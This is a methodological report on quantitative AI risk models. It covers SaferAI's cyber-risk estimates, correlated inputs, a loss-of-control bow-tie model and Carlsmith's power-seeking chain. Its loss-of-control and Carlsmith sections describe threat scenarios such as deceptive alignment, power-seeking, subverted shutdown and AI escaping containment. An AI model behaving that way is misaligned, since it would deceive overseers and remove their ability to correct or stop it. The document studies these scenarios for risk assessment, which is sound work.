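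SaferAI estimated one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, with a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, discuss their reasons and revise their estimates. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. For each factor and each level of benchmark performance, the specialists gave a best guess, a range, and their confidence that the true value lay within it. According to SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, this scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts, and a human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

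The team used Shapley values to divide the increase in risk due to AI, not the uncertainty about it, among the factors in each model. Logarithms make the calculation simple. If AI doubled the probability of success and quadrupled the damage, the probability of success would account for one third of the increase on a logarithmic scale and the damage for two thirds. No factor dominated across the nine models, and one that mattered a great deal in one scenario could be negligible in another. Attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. In the ransomware scenario, most of the rise in attack success with the AI of late 2025 came from better success at privilege escalation, which means gaining more control over a system than an intruder first has. For an AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks in the study, the contributions were more even.

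SaferAI calculated delta indices to analyze the uncertainty. No single factor was enough to explain the distribution of total risk, and the team concluded that all four contribute similarly. Low deltas alone would not establish this. In the worked example, leakage has a delta of only 0.30 but accounts for almost half the variance on the log scale. Sobol indices would be a useful addition. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) applies them to the type of model SaferAI uses, a network of variables linked by conditional probabilities.

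The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the amount of damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Part of the difference between quantities and probabilities may be an artefact, because a probability cannot exceed 1 while a quantity has no upper limit.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded in the ransomware scenario, the only one both groups assessed, where the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. The risk estimates from the other eight models may therefore be too low, and their Shapley and delta results depend on the same simulated answers.

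In two of those eight, large-company ransomware and state espionage, the AI of late 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts expected the tools to mislead attackers or slow them down. But some of the apparent reduction arose because the experts tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline estimates had, which lowers the mean even if the central guess stays the same.

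SaferAI warns against basing decisions directly on the estimates without further validation, and had not yet compared them with real incidents when it wrote the post. It considers them more suitable for setting priorities. That seems reasonable for the ransomware model, but a ranking also depends on the quality of the estimates, and for eight of the nine scenarios the estimates came from a method SaferAI calls experimental.

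Work in 2026 has concentrated on the method. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) develops a way to evaluate simulated expert panels, and cites earlier work in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with people's but were biased upwards. SaferAI found the opposite bias, so a reviewer cannot apply a standard correction. SaferAI has also begun applying its method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes the same combination of Delphi panels and Monte Carlo simulation for biological risk, but warns that the experts would have to reason about attacks that have never happened, without the decades of incident records available for cyberattacks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts. It reports no consensus on the state of the art in AI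 risk modelling and lists model validation as an open question.

### What the analysis takes as given

A global analysis reflects only the uncertainty that the modeller puts in, so Sobol indices and Shapley shares cannot show that an input's range is too narrow. If the developer in the worked example again gave safeguards too narrow a range, this time 1.3% to 3% for leakage, leakage's share of the variance on the log scale would fall from 48% to 3%. The chance of exceeding the line would fall from 10.5% to 4.3%, and the mean from 0.00061 to 0.00024.

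The results also depend on the shape of each input's distribution. A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, so in the worked example about one draw in 400 gives a leakage above 100%, which is impossible. Capping leakage at 100% lowers the mean by only 3% but cuts the variance by 38%. Measures based on variance can therefore depend heavily on a part of the distribution for which there is no evidence, so a reviewer should recalculate them with a different shape before relying on them.

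The analysis also takes the equations as given, so it cannot detect a missing pathway. The formulas for a product assume that the inputs are independent, as SaferAI's models do. A commenter on SaferAI's post argued that if experts agree about each step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about the model, and a simulation that uses only the organisers' model won't show that disagreement. SaferAI would like to ask experts for the total as well, and use their answers to find where its breakdown into steps is unrealistic.

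## Inputs that are wrong together

In the worked example, the one-in-ten chance of crossing the tolerance line depends on drawing each input independently, so a run with an unusually high number of attempts is no more likely than any other to have high uplift or high leakage. If the inputs tend to be wrong in the same direction, independent draws make the range of results too narrow.

The narrowing comes from errors that cancel. Suppose a model adds up n paths to harm of similar size, each with standard deviation s, and any two paths have correlation r. The standard deviation of their average is

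s × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)r)

With six independent paths, this is 41% of s. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 76% of s, and adding more paths cannot bring it below 71%.

A product behaves similarly on the log scale, where a correlation of r between two inputs with standard deviations s_i and s_j adds 2r × s_i × s_j to the variance of the result. In the worked example, a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of each pair of the four inputs raises that variance from 4.07 to 9.60.

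| Correlation between all inputs, log scale | Chance of exceeding the line | 95th percentile, added attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5% | 0.0022 |
| 0.2 | 16% | 0.0049 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 0.013 |
| 1 | 26% | 0.048 |

The median stays at 0.00008 in every row, so a developer who reports only the base case would not notice the difference. Perfect correlation also makes the worst corner more plausible, because the chance that all four inputs lie beyond their high-risk ends rises from one in 160,000 to one in 20. The mean is even more sensitive to correlation. Even with leakage capped at 100%, a correlation of 0.1 raises the mean from about 0.0006 to 0.001, which is the tolerance line.

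### Where the dependence comes from

A single capability can raise several inputs. A model that is better at solving practical problems would give attackers more uplift, and its reputation might attract more attempts. If attackers can also use the model to reword refused requests, leakage rises too. An analyst who underestimates the capability will underestimate all three inputs.

A single flaw can also defeat several safeguards at once. This dependence between events changes the estimate itself as well as the range around it. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add no protection.

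To see which case is closer to reality, they compared seven techniques for training or designing safe AI against seven conditions that could make a technique fail. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model are all cheap to use, and they share almost all their failure conditions. Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable if a model generalises from its safety training in a dangerous way. The comparison rests on argument rather than measured failures, and it is not fully consistent. The text suggests that one technique, iterated amplification, may be prone to deception and collusion, but the summary table lists it as vulnerable to neither. The comparison is good evidence that shared failures are plausible, but it can't be used to set a correlation in a risk chain.

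Finally, several inputs may come from the same person or publication. If a cautious expert supplies four inputs, all four are likely to be cautious.

### A model of loss of control

*Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (preprint, June 2026) estimates a 12.8% chance of losing control by 2070, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. Its bow-tie diagram has six threats on the left, the loss of control in the middle and the consequences on the right, with barriers between each threat and the loss of control. The model multiplies each threat's probability by the failure probabilities of its barriers, then adds the six results.

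| Threat | Probability | Barriers and their chances of failing | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 15% | Containment 60%, compute controls 40%, scalable alignment 45% | 1.6% |
| Power-seeking | 18% | Red-team testing 50%, international governance 55%, compute controls 40% | 2.0% |
| Deceptive alignment | 20% | Corrigibility training 60%, interpretability and monitoring 50%, scalable alignment 45% | 2.7% |
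| Lock-in of the AI's values | 12% | Value-update protocols 55%, interpretability and monitoring 50%, scalable alignment 45% | 1.5% |
| Subverted shutdown | 14% | Hardware failsafe 65%, kill switches 60%, compute controls 40% | 2.2% |
| Malicious misuse | 10% | Access control 45%, international governance 55% | 2.5% |

Deceptive alignment means an AI pretends to share its developers' goals. Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to accept correction, and interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. Scalable alignment covers methods meant to keep working as AI becomes more capable.

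These most likely values give a total of 12.4%. Each input has a triangular distribution, whose probability rises in a straight line from the lowest value to the most likely one, then falls in a straight line to the highest. For every barrier, the lowest and highest values are 10 percentage points either side of the most likely one. The simulation made 1,000 runs, drawing each of the 6 threat probabilities and 17 barrier values separately every time.

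With 23 independent inputs, a run in which every input is above its median should occur about once in eight million runs, so the simulation almost certainly didn't test what happens if the analysts were too optimistic about every input. The published table has enough information to calculate that case. With all 23 inputs at their low ends, the chance of losing control is about 4.3%, and with all at their high ends it is about 30%. Those are extremes, but if the inputs always rose and fell together, the 90% interval would still run from 6.4% to 23.5%, which is 17 percentage points wide, compared with 3 in the preprint.

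The preprint's own tornado diagram, which varies inputs in groups, points to the same problem. Its widest bar runs from about 8.2% to 17.9% and shows the effect of moving all six threat probabilities together while every barrier stays fixed. That bar is three times as wide as the interval for the whole model, whose simulation treats the threat probabilities as independent. The bar is wider partly because it spans the full input ranges, while the interval leaves out the outer 10% of results. But if the threat probabilities moved together only between their 5th and 95th percentiles, the result would still run from 9.6% to 16.4%.

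The barriers have a similar problem. Scalable alignment appears in three paths with the same range each time, yet the simulation draws a separate value for each path. In a single run, scalable alignment might fail 38% of the time against self-improvement and 52% of the time against deceptive alignment. Compute controls also appear three times, and governance and interpretability twice each, so four barriers fill 10 of the 17 places. Nothing in the table suggests that the analysts expected a barrier to work better against one threat than another, although it could.

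But using one draw for each repeated barrier widens the interval by only about a fifth. The more serious dependence comes from the shared sources. The notes for all 23 inputs cite either Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 paper on power-seeking AI or a 2025 RAND report on extinction risk. Twelve of the notes say that the analysts had no direct quote for the value and inferred it. If the analysts tended to infer failure rates that were too low from general remarks about a barrier's weaknesses, they probably did so for many barriers.

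The preprint lists the independence of barriers as an assumption and warns that correlated failures could make the estimate too low. It also interprets the narrow intervals as a sign of robustness under the given assumptions. That interpretation is hard to accept because the independence assumption is much of the reason the intervals are narrow.

### Putting dependence into the model

The easiest fix is to draw a shared input once per run and use that value everywhere the input appears. In a spreadsheet, this means keeping the value for scalable alignment in one cell that all three paths refer to. This method requires no new judgement about how strongly the inputs are correlated.

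For inputs that are related but not identical, an analyst can fill in a correlation matrix, a table with one coefficient for each pair. The coefficients have to be compatible: if A and B rise together almost perfectly, and so do B and C, A and C cannot be strongly opposed. A copula then joins the separate distributions into a joint one without changing any of them. The most common type is the Gaussian copula. The computer draws a set of correlated values from bell curves, converts each to a percentile, and takes the value at that percentile of the matching input's distribution. The correlated rows for the worked example are equivalent to using this method.

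The choice of copula matters because a correlation coefficient does not fully specify how inputs depend on each other. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, take two events with probabilities of 29% and 22%. If the events are independent, the chance that both occur is 6.4%. A correlation of 0.2 raises it to 10.1% under one definition of correlation between events and 7.0% under another. Copulas can also differ in tail dependence, the tendency of extreme values to occur together. A Gaussian copula has none in the limit unless the correlation is perfect, so it may understate the probability of the combinations that matter most for a catastrophe. Touzet and colleagues list copulas among the tools for AI risk models but note that the right one can be hard to select. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*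 (2026), a paper on pricing AI services, finds no loss history from which to estimate tail dependence for AI catastrophes and describes analogies, such as cloud outages, as the only alternative.

Nuclear engineers have a simpler method for safeguards that may fail together. The beta-factor model assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all the components at once. For two similar components that each fail with probability Q, the chance that both fail is approximately

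βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

If the worked example's 2% leakage comes from two filters that each miss 14% of the added risk (0.14 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02), a β of 0.1 raises leakage to 3.0%, and a β of 0.5 raises it to 7.5%. The effect grows with the number of layers. In Dung and Mai's example of ten techniques, a β of 0.1 raises the chance of total failure from one in ten billion to about one in a hundred. After the first few layers, finding and removing a shared cause reduces risk far more than adding another safeguard.

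An analyst who cannot defend any value of β can use the Fréchet bounds, which hold for any dependence between two events. If the events have probabilities a and b, the chance that both occur lies between max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b). For the two filters, this puts leakage between 0% and 14%. If the analyst is confident that one filter's failure never makes the other's less likely, the lower bound rises to 2%, and the added frequency is between 0.00008 and 0.00056 attacks a year.

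Ferson and colleagues applied such bounds to the control system of a pressurised air tank. The usual calculation, which assumes that failures are independent, gives a rupture probability of 3.5 in 100,000 each time the system operates. With no assumption about dependence, the probability lies between 3 and 14 in 100,000. Most of the increase comes from one branch in which two things have to fail together. That branch is negligible if the failures are independent, but could dominate if they coincide. Applying the same method to the barriers within each path of the loss-of-control model, with every input at its most likely value, gives a range from 0% to about 38%.

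### How much dependence to assume

Assuming that inputs are fully dependent is unrealistic, and a developer could object that it is no better than assuming they are independent. Staff at the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, and at Idaho National Laboratory warn that uncertainties in their own models can lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure, which can distort decisions.

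Dependence between inputs can also lower the risk. If years with many attempts are mostly years with many incompetent attackers, N and p move in opposite directions. In the worked example, a correlation of −0.5 between their logarithms lowers the chance of exceeding the line from 10.5% to 8.6%. In the loss-of-control model, adding the probabilities of the six paths assumes that no two paths occur together, which gives the highest possible total. If the less likely paths led to loss of control only when the most likely one did too, the chance of loss of control would be 2.7%, the same as for the most likely path alone.

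But the objection doesn't justify assuming zero correlation, which is also a specific claim about the world and often the least plausible one. The worked example suggests that a reviewer may not need a precise figure. A correlation of 0.2 already produces more than a third of the increase from independence to full dependence, and 0.5 produces about two thirds. A reviewer can ask for the result at several values and see whether the decision changes. If the inputs have an identifiable shared cause, such as one source behind a dozen of them, the developer should model it or explain why it doesn't matter.

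Ferson and colleagues would go further and have analysts assume nothing about dependence by default, treating inputs as independent only where they can justify it. They respond to the complaint that the resulting bounds are too wide by saying that narrowing them takes evidence about the inputs or their dependence. That evidence is scarce for AI misuse, so the bounds will often extend to both sides of the tolerance line and leave the decision open. They still help check whether a developer's estimate falls below the line only because the developer assumed that its safeguards fail independently.

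## Testing the structure of the model

The methods described so far do not change the model's formula, so if the formula omits a pathway to harm, every result omits it too, however wide the input ranges are.

The worked example has such a gap, because its formula leaves out new attackers drawn in by the AI model. The earlier calculation, in which attempts doubled from two a year to four, left out the safeguards. Suppose the safeguards are on, but the new attackers go ahead even when the safeguards block the model's help. Each attempt then succeeds with probability 0.001 × (1 + 2 × 0.02) = 0.00104. Four attempts give 0.00416 successful attacks a year, compared with 0.002 in a world without the model, so the model adds 0.00216. That is 27 times the base case and twice the tolerance line. Setting N to 4 in the original formula gives only 0.00016, because the formula treats all four attempts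 as ones that would have happened anyway. An analyst would have to enter 54 attempts a year to get 0.00216, but the range for N stops at 6.

### Why people overlook missing branches

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice such gaps. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. Theirs sorted the reasons a car might not start into six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. People who saw the whole tree divided 100 imagined failures among the branches and put an average of 7.8 in the seventh.

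Another group saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The first group had put 39 failures under those three, so the second group should have put about 47 under "all other problems", but it put only 14. Experienced mechanics did better, though they still raised the number under "all other problems" by only about half as much as they should have.

*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, trace the effect mainly to availability, the tendency to judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind. A diagram brings to mind the causes it shows, so a reviewer who starts from the developer's diagram is likely to miss the same branches the developer missed. For the same reason, a small allowance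 for "other pathways" is weak evidence that those pathways add little risk.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known risk chain for loss of control over AI comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He asks whether AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic and lasting loss of humanity's potential, by 2070. He considers systems that make plans, understand what gaining power would involve, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

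| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
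| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the product of the step probabilities to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit every step. Using low and high values for the steps, he gets estimates from about 1% to about 40%. He says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations on his mind.

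In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% without giving new values for the steps. Modest increases in the first five steps, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, would be enough to do this, as would raising the third step alone from 40% to 78%. Those are very different changes of mind, and a reader can't tell whether either happened. He may also have come to give more weight to routes outside the chain.

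### Bates's resampling

The health economist Alex Bates, who posts online as Froolow, applied his field's methods to this chain in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022). He surveyed 42 readers of websites where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. His version assumes that someone builds the AI, so it drops Carlsmith's first step. To exclude misuse, it adds a step for the chance that nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task. The average estimates for the six steps were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, and their product is 18.7%.

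Bates thought this figure misleading because it ignores the spread of the answers. He borrowed a method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations. For each of the six steps, a computer separately picks one respondent's answer at random, then multiplies the six answers. Bates did this 5,000 times. About 51% of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. He concluded that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

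The products are mostly low because a high probability at one step cannot make up for a low one at another. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% does not raise the result.

His headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds of all 5,000 products, converted back to a probability. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the geometric mean of n odds is the nth root of their product. For probabilities of 10% and 0.1%, the odds are 0.111 and 0.001, and their geometric mean is 0.0105, or a probability of about 1%. The simple mean of the two probabilities is about 5%. The geometric mean of odds gives far more weight to very small probabilities than the simple mean does.

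Bates then looked for the step that best separates safe worlds from dangerous ones by comparing the answers behind products below 3% with those behind products above 35%. Leaving aside the step about deliberate misuse, the most informative was the fifth, whether humans could contain an AI that was already seeking power. The essay's summary instead names the difficulty of making AI safe, but the analysis supports containment. Self-described experts also gave a higher probability of failing to contain the AI, averaging 75.9% against 57.0% for all respondents. Bates attributes almost all of the gap between the experts' total of 29.6% and the full group's 18.7% to this step. This overstates the step's effect, because putting the experts' containment figure into the full group's chain raises the total only to 24.9%, which closes a little over half of the gap.

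### Objections to the 1.6%

Critics of the essay soon asked for other summaries of the same answers, and Bates supplied them. All the figures in this table come from his survey.

| Calculation | Geometric mean of odds | Simple mean |
|---|---|---|
| Average each step, then multiply | 18.7% | 9.7% |
| Resample the steps, then average the products | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| Multiply each respondent's own answers, then average | 2.3% | 17.3% |

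One objection is that disagreement between people is not the same as one person's uncertainty. Suppose Ann gives 10% for each of six steps and Ben gives 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million for Ann and 94% for Ben, which average 47%. Someone who thinks either Ann or Ben is right should be near 47%. Resampling mostly mixes their answers, for example three of Ann's with three of Ben's, and the products average 2.6%. Bates accepts that his result describes what a community believes and is only as good as the community's judgement.

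The mixing matters less if people's answers about different steps are unrelated. Bates checked and found few strong correlations, mostly involving the difficulty of making AI safe. He considered independence a reasonable assumption, but agreed that any critical flaw in the essay was likely to be in that assumption. The table suggests that the flaw is serious, because keeping each person's answers together raises the simple mean from 9.7% to 17.3%. People who are pessimistic about one step therefore tend to be pessimistic about others. Bates replied that an error of about this size is tolerable when the uncertainty spans a factor of ten or more, but it is too large for a decision that depends on whether the risk is 10% or 17%.

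A third objection concerns expected risk, the figure that matters to anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention. If each product is the risk in a world that people might be living in, the overall probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean of the products. That mean can't be as low as 1.6%, because the 5% of worlds with a risk of 50% or more alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points. Bates answered that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean and that any single average hides what matters. He gave the example of a house that may have faulty wiring. An owner who knows only that the average risk of fire is 10% a year will buy expensive insurance. An owner who learns that the risk is 50% for houses wired by a bad electrician and 1% for the rest will find out who wired the house. That is a good reason to publish the distribution, but 1.6% is still too low as an estimate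 of expected risk.

The headline estimate also depends on a few extreme answers. When Bates removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers for each step, the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

The survey also gives reason to question the chain itself. Bates asked respondents directly for the chance of catastrophe, and the geometric mean of odds was 23.2%. The like-for-like comparison is with the 2.3% that comes from multiplying each person's own answers, which is about a tenth as large. Bates instead compared the direct estimate with 18.7% and judged the answers consistent. Respondents may have had in mind routes to catastrophe that the chain leaves out, or they may have been bad at multiplying probabilities, and we can't tell which from the survey.

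### Adding time to the chain

In a second essay, Bates changed the model's structure but kept the average probabilities for the steps. Carlsmith's chain of steps leaves out when events happen, so it can't represent whether a catastrophe comes before the research that would prevent it. Bates gave each event a date drawn from his survey and ran the simulation thousands of times. He counted an AI catastrophe only if it came before a complete solution to AI safety and before any unrelated catastrophe, such as a nuclear war. The estimated risk fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%.

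The median respondent expected a catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution in 2060, so in a model built only on typical dates, the solution would always arrive too late. But about 20% of respondents expected the solution first, and the simulation includes their dates.

Bates doesn't say that his version is better overall, which treats the solution as a single event and assumes that research lacks time rather than money or talent. He also points out that the structural assumption that only one dangerous AI ever appears has the opposite effect and lowers the estimate. If two appeared, and each independently had the 57% chance of escaping containment that his respondents gave, the chance that at least one escaped would be 82%. The product of the average answers would rise from 18.7% to about 27%.

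### Whether catastrophe or safety needs every step

In Carlsmith's model, catastrophe occurs only if all six steps happen. Adding another step can only lower the estimated probability of catastrophe or leave it unchanged, while adding a separate pathway to catastrophe can only raise it or leave it unchanged. A modeller can therefore change the estimate substantially without changing any existing input.

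Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for a way in which long chains go wrong. Someone splits an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and takes the small product as proof that the event is unlikely. Carlsmith lists three ways this can happen:

- People find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened, so they set the later probabilities too low.
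- People avoid very high probabilities. Ten steps that are nearly certain, each cautiously given 90%, have a product of only 35%.
- The event may happen by a route that skips some of the steps. For this reason Carlsmith regards his own figure as a lower bound.

He also defends long chains, because a short one can hide how many things have to go wrong, and some events do need many steps. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He doubts this proves much, since he was already used to the six-step numbers. He also restated the argument in positive terms, as the chance that at least one step fails, and got 95%. This guards against the effect of negative wording but keeps the same logic.

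The AI researcher Nate Soares reversed this structure in 2022, arguing that catastrophe is the default and that several things must all go right to prevent it. With four independent conditions, each with a probability of 50%, a model in which catastrophe requires all four gives a risk of 6.25%, while a model in which safety requires all four gives 93.75%. Soares did not attach probabilities to his conditions, so nobody could compare his version's result with Carlsmith's. When critics told Bates that the chain was biased towards low results, he replied that they should publish a model of their own. His search had found only Carlsmith's chain and ten reviews that put new numbers into it. He had also tried merging some of the steps, which made extremely low results rarer but barely changed the geometric mean. His reply is reasonable, but the lack of a published alternative is not evidence that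 the chain is right.

The philosopher Marco Grossi examined a model of the first kind. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, comments on a paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which AI destroys humanity only if four layers of protection all fail:

- Technical limits stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research.
- Powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
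- Humans detect and disable any AI that has dangerous goals.

If each layer has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 6.25%. But Grossi expects humans to use AI to oversee AI, which works only if the overseeing AI has safe goals. If half of the methods of oversight depend on the third layer in this way, oversight fails 75% of the time once that layer has failed, and the risk rises to 9.4%. He describes this as an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%. If a third of the methods depend on the third layer and another third on a research ban, the risk is 10.4%.

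Grossi then adds a catch-all layer for protections that nobody has thought of. Giving it a 50% chance of failing halves the original risk to 3.1%. If the layer contains four separate protections, each with a 50% chance of failing, the risk falls to 0.39%. He concludes that nobody has a sensible basis for a number here, or even a range. His own higher figures have the same weakness, because they depend on how he divided oversight into types. Someone with no evidence can therefore get 0.39% or 10.4%, depending on how they define the layers.

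He also describes how trying to strengthen one layer can weaken another, which a model with independent layers can't represent. For example, an attempt to ban AI research might fail but still deprive safety research of funding, leaving humans less able to oversee the AI that eventually appears.

### What a reviewer does

A reviewer should rebuild the model before studying the developer's version, starting from the harm and the evidence and writing down the routes by which the harm could occur. The reviewer can then compare these routes with the developer's diagram. The order matters, given the fault-tree experiments. Recoding the formula from its written description also exposes simple mistakes, such as an input that the spreadsheet uses twice.

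For each step, the reviewer asks whether the harm could happen without it. If so, the model needs another pathway. For each safeguard, the reviewer asks what else would stop working if it failed. The experts who supply the inputs should also estimate the total, as SaferAI proposes.

The next task is to run the developer's inputs through several defensible model structures. Every input below keeps its base-case value from the worked example. The second row treats leakage as the share of new attackers who get the AI model's full help.

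| Structure | Added attacks a year |
|---|---|
| Original chain | 0.00008 |
| The model doubles attempts, but new attackers give up if the safeguards stop them | 0.0002 |
| 5% of attempts take a route without safeguards | 0.00028 |
| The model doubles attempts, and new attackers go ahead regardless | 0.0022 |

The results differ by a factor of 27, and only the last is above the tolerance line of 0.001. The reviewer should report all four. Their equal-weight average, 0.0007, is below the line, but nothing in the evidence supports equal weights. If the other three structures share the remaining weight equally, the average is above the line when the last one has more than about 41% of the weight.

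The second and fourth rows differ only in what people do after the AI model refuses to help them, so that is the fact to look for. A study of how past attackers responded to early setbacks might provide evidence of this, but more tests of the filters wouldn't.

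## Switching values: how wrong an input must be to cross the tolerance line

A switching value is the value an input must reach for the result to cross the tolerance line. One example is the 41% weight at which the average of the four model structures crossed the line. Analysts find a switching value by starting from the result that would change the decision and working back to the input, whereas most sensitivity analysis starts from an input's range and calculates the effect on the result.

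### Finding the value

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, defines a switching value as the point at which a proposal stops being value for money. It tells officials to calculate switching values for the option they prefer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write down the result at which the decision changes.
2. Hold all the other inputs at their base-case values.
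3. Solve for the remaining input, by algebra or by trying numbers in a spreadsheet.
4. Compare the answer with the evidence about that input.

HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) applies this to an imaginary project that costs £2 million to set up. Its benefits are worth £3.54 million and its running costs are £958,000, so the set-up cost could rise by 29%, to £2.582 million, before the project lost money. Whether 29% is a comfortable margin depends on how wrong such estimates usually are. For unusual civil engineering projects, the same guidance suggests adding up to 66% to the planned cost, so 29% would be a thin margin for one of those. Nobody has a comparable record of errors in AI risk estimates, which makes the fourth step harder.

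In the worked example, the tolerance line is 12.5 times the base case. Because the inputs multiply, any one of N, p, U − 1 or leakage would have to be 12.5 times its base value to reach the line on its own.

| Input | Base case | High-risk end of range | Switching value, others at base case | Switching value, others uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, attempts a year | 2 | 6 | 25 | 4.1 |
| p, success without AI | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.0026 |
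| U, uplift | 3 | 9 | 26 | 5.7 |
| e, safeguard efficacy | 98% | 80% | 75% | 91.3% |

All four switching values lie outside the stated ranges when the other inputs are held at their base-case values. The last column shows the value of each input at which the expected frequency reaches the tolerance line when the other three vary over the lognormal distributions used earlier. These four values all lie inside the ranges, because the expected frequency is already 7.7 times the base case. A developer that publishes only the first set is assuming that its guesses for the other three inputs are exactly right.

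### Inputs without a defensible distribution

The ordinary switching value needs no probability distribution. Nobody can defend a particular distribution for the number of serious attempts a year, but people who disagree about it may still agree that 25 is too high. HM Treasury recommends the same approach when officials cannot price a benefit. The officials calculate what it would have to be worth for the project to break even, then explain whether past evidence makes that value likely.

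Medical researchers call this method threshold analysis and use it to check whether flaws in trials could change a treatment recommendation. A network meta-analysis combines trials that each compare only some of the available treatments, and estimates which treatment is best overall. Reviewers can grade each trial's quality, but they can't tell from the grade whether the trial's flaws affect the recommendation. In *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis* (2016), Caldwell, Ades and colleagues instead asked how large the bias in each comparison would have to be to change the recommendation, and what the new recommendation would be.

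Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta-analysis*, replaced the trial and error in this method with a formula. For each rival treatment,

bias needed = lead of the best treatment ÷ change in that lead per unit of bias in the trial

The smallest answer in each direction is the threshold. The formula requires no assumption about where the bias comes from.

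Phillippo and colleagues tested threshold analysis on 14 trials of six drug treatments that dissolve blood clots. In one trial, shifting the result by 0.01 on the logarithmic scale used for such comparisons would have changed the recommended treatment. In seven others, no believable bias would have changed it. In a larger analysis of 41 treatments for social anxiety, only five of the 84 direct comparisons had a threshold below 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large effect in behavioural science. A reviewer could therefore concentrate on those five. *Psychological interventions for harmful gambling*, a review of 52 trials, used threshold analysis to check guideline recommendations that rested on evidence of low or very low quality.

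The method works less well if the available evidence cannot distinguish the base case from the switching value. In the worked example, p would have to be 1 in 80 instead of 1 in 1,000. To rule out 1 in 80 with 95% confidence, an analyst would need to see about 240 attempts fail in a row, which would take 120 years at two a year. Testers could check much sooner whether a filter's efficacy is as low as 75%, provided the test resembles a real attack. Judging a switching value implausible is still a judgement about probability, though a coarser one than drawing a whole distribution.

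### Two or more inputs at once

When two inputs are in doubt, a line of switching values replaces the single point. With N and p at their base-case values, the result reaches the tolerance line when

(U − 1) × (1 − e) = 0.5

This curve is the frontier, and combinations above it cross the tolerance line. The table gives points on this frontier and on a second one for twice as many attempts.

| Safeguard efficacy | Uplift that reaches the line, 2 attempts a year | Uplift that reaches the line, 4 attempts a year |
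|---|---|---|
| 99% | 51 | 26 |
| 98% (base case) | 26 | 13.5 |
| 95% | 11 | 6 |
| 90% | 6 | 3.5 |
| 80% | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| 75% | 3 | 2 |

If efficacy is 80%, an uplift of 3.5 reaches the tolerance line, which is only slightly above the base case of 3. If uplift is 9, efficacy has to fall only to 93.75%. The frontier is a straight line when U − 1 and leakage are plotted on logarithmic scales, and the base case lies some distance below it.

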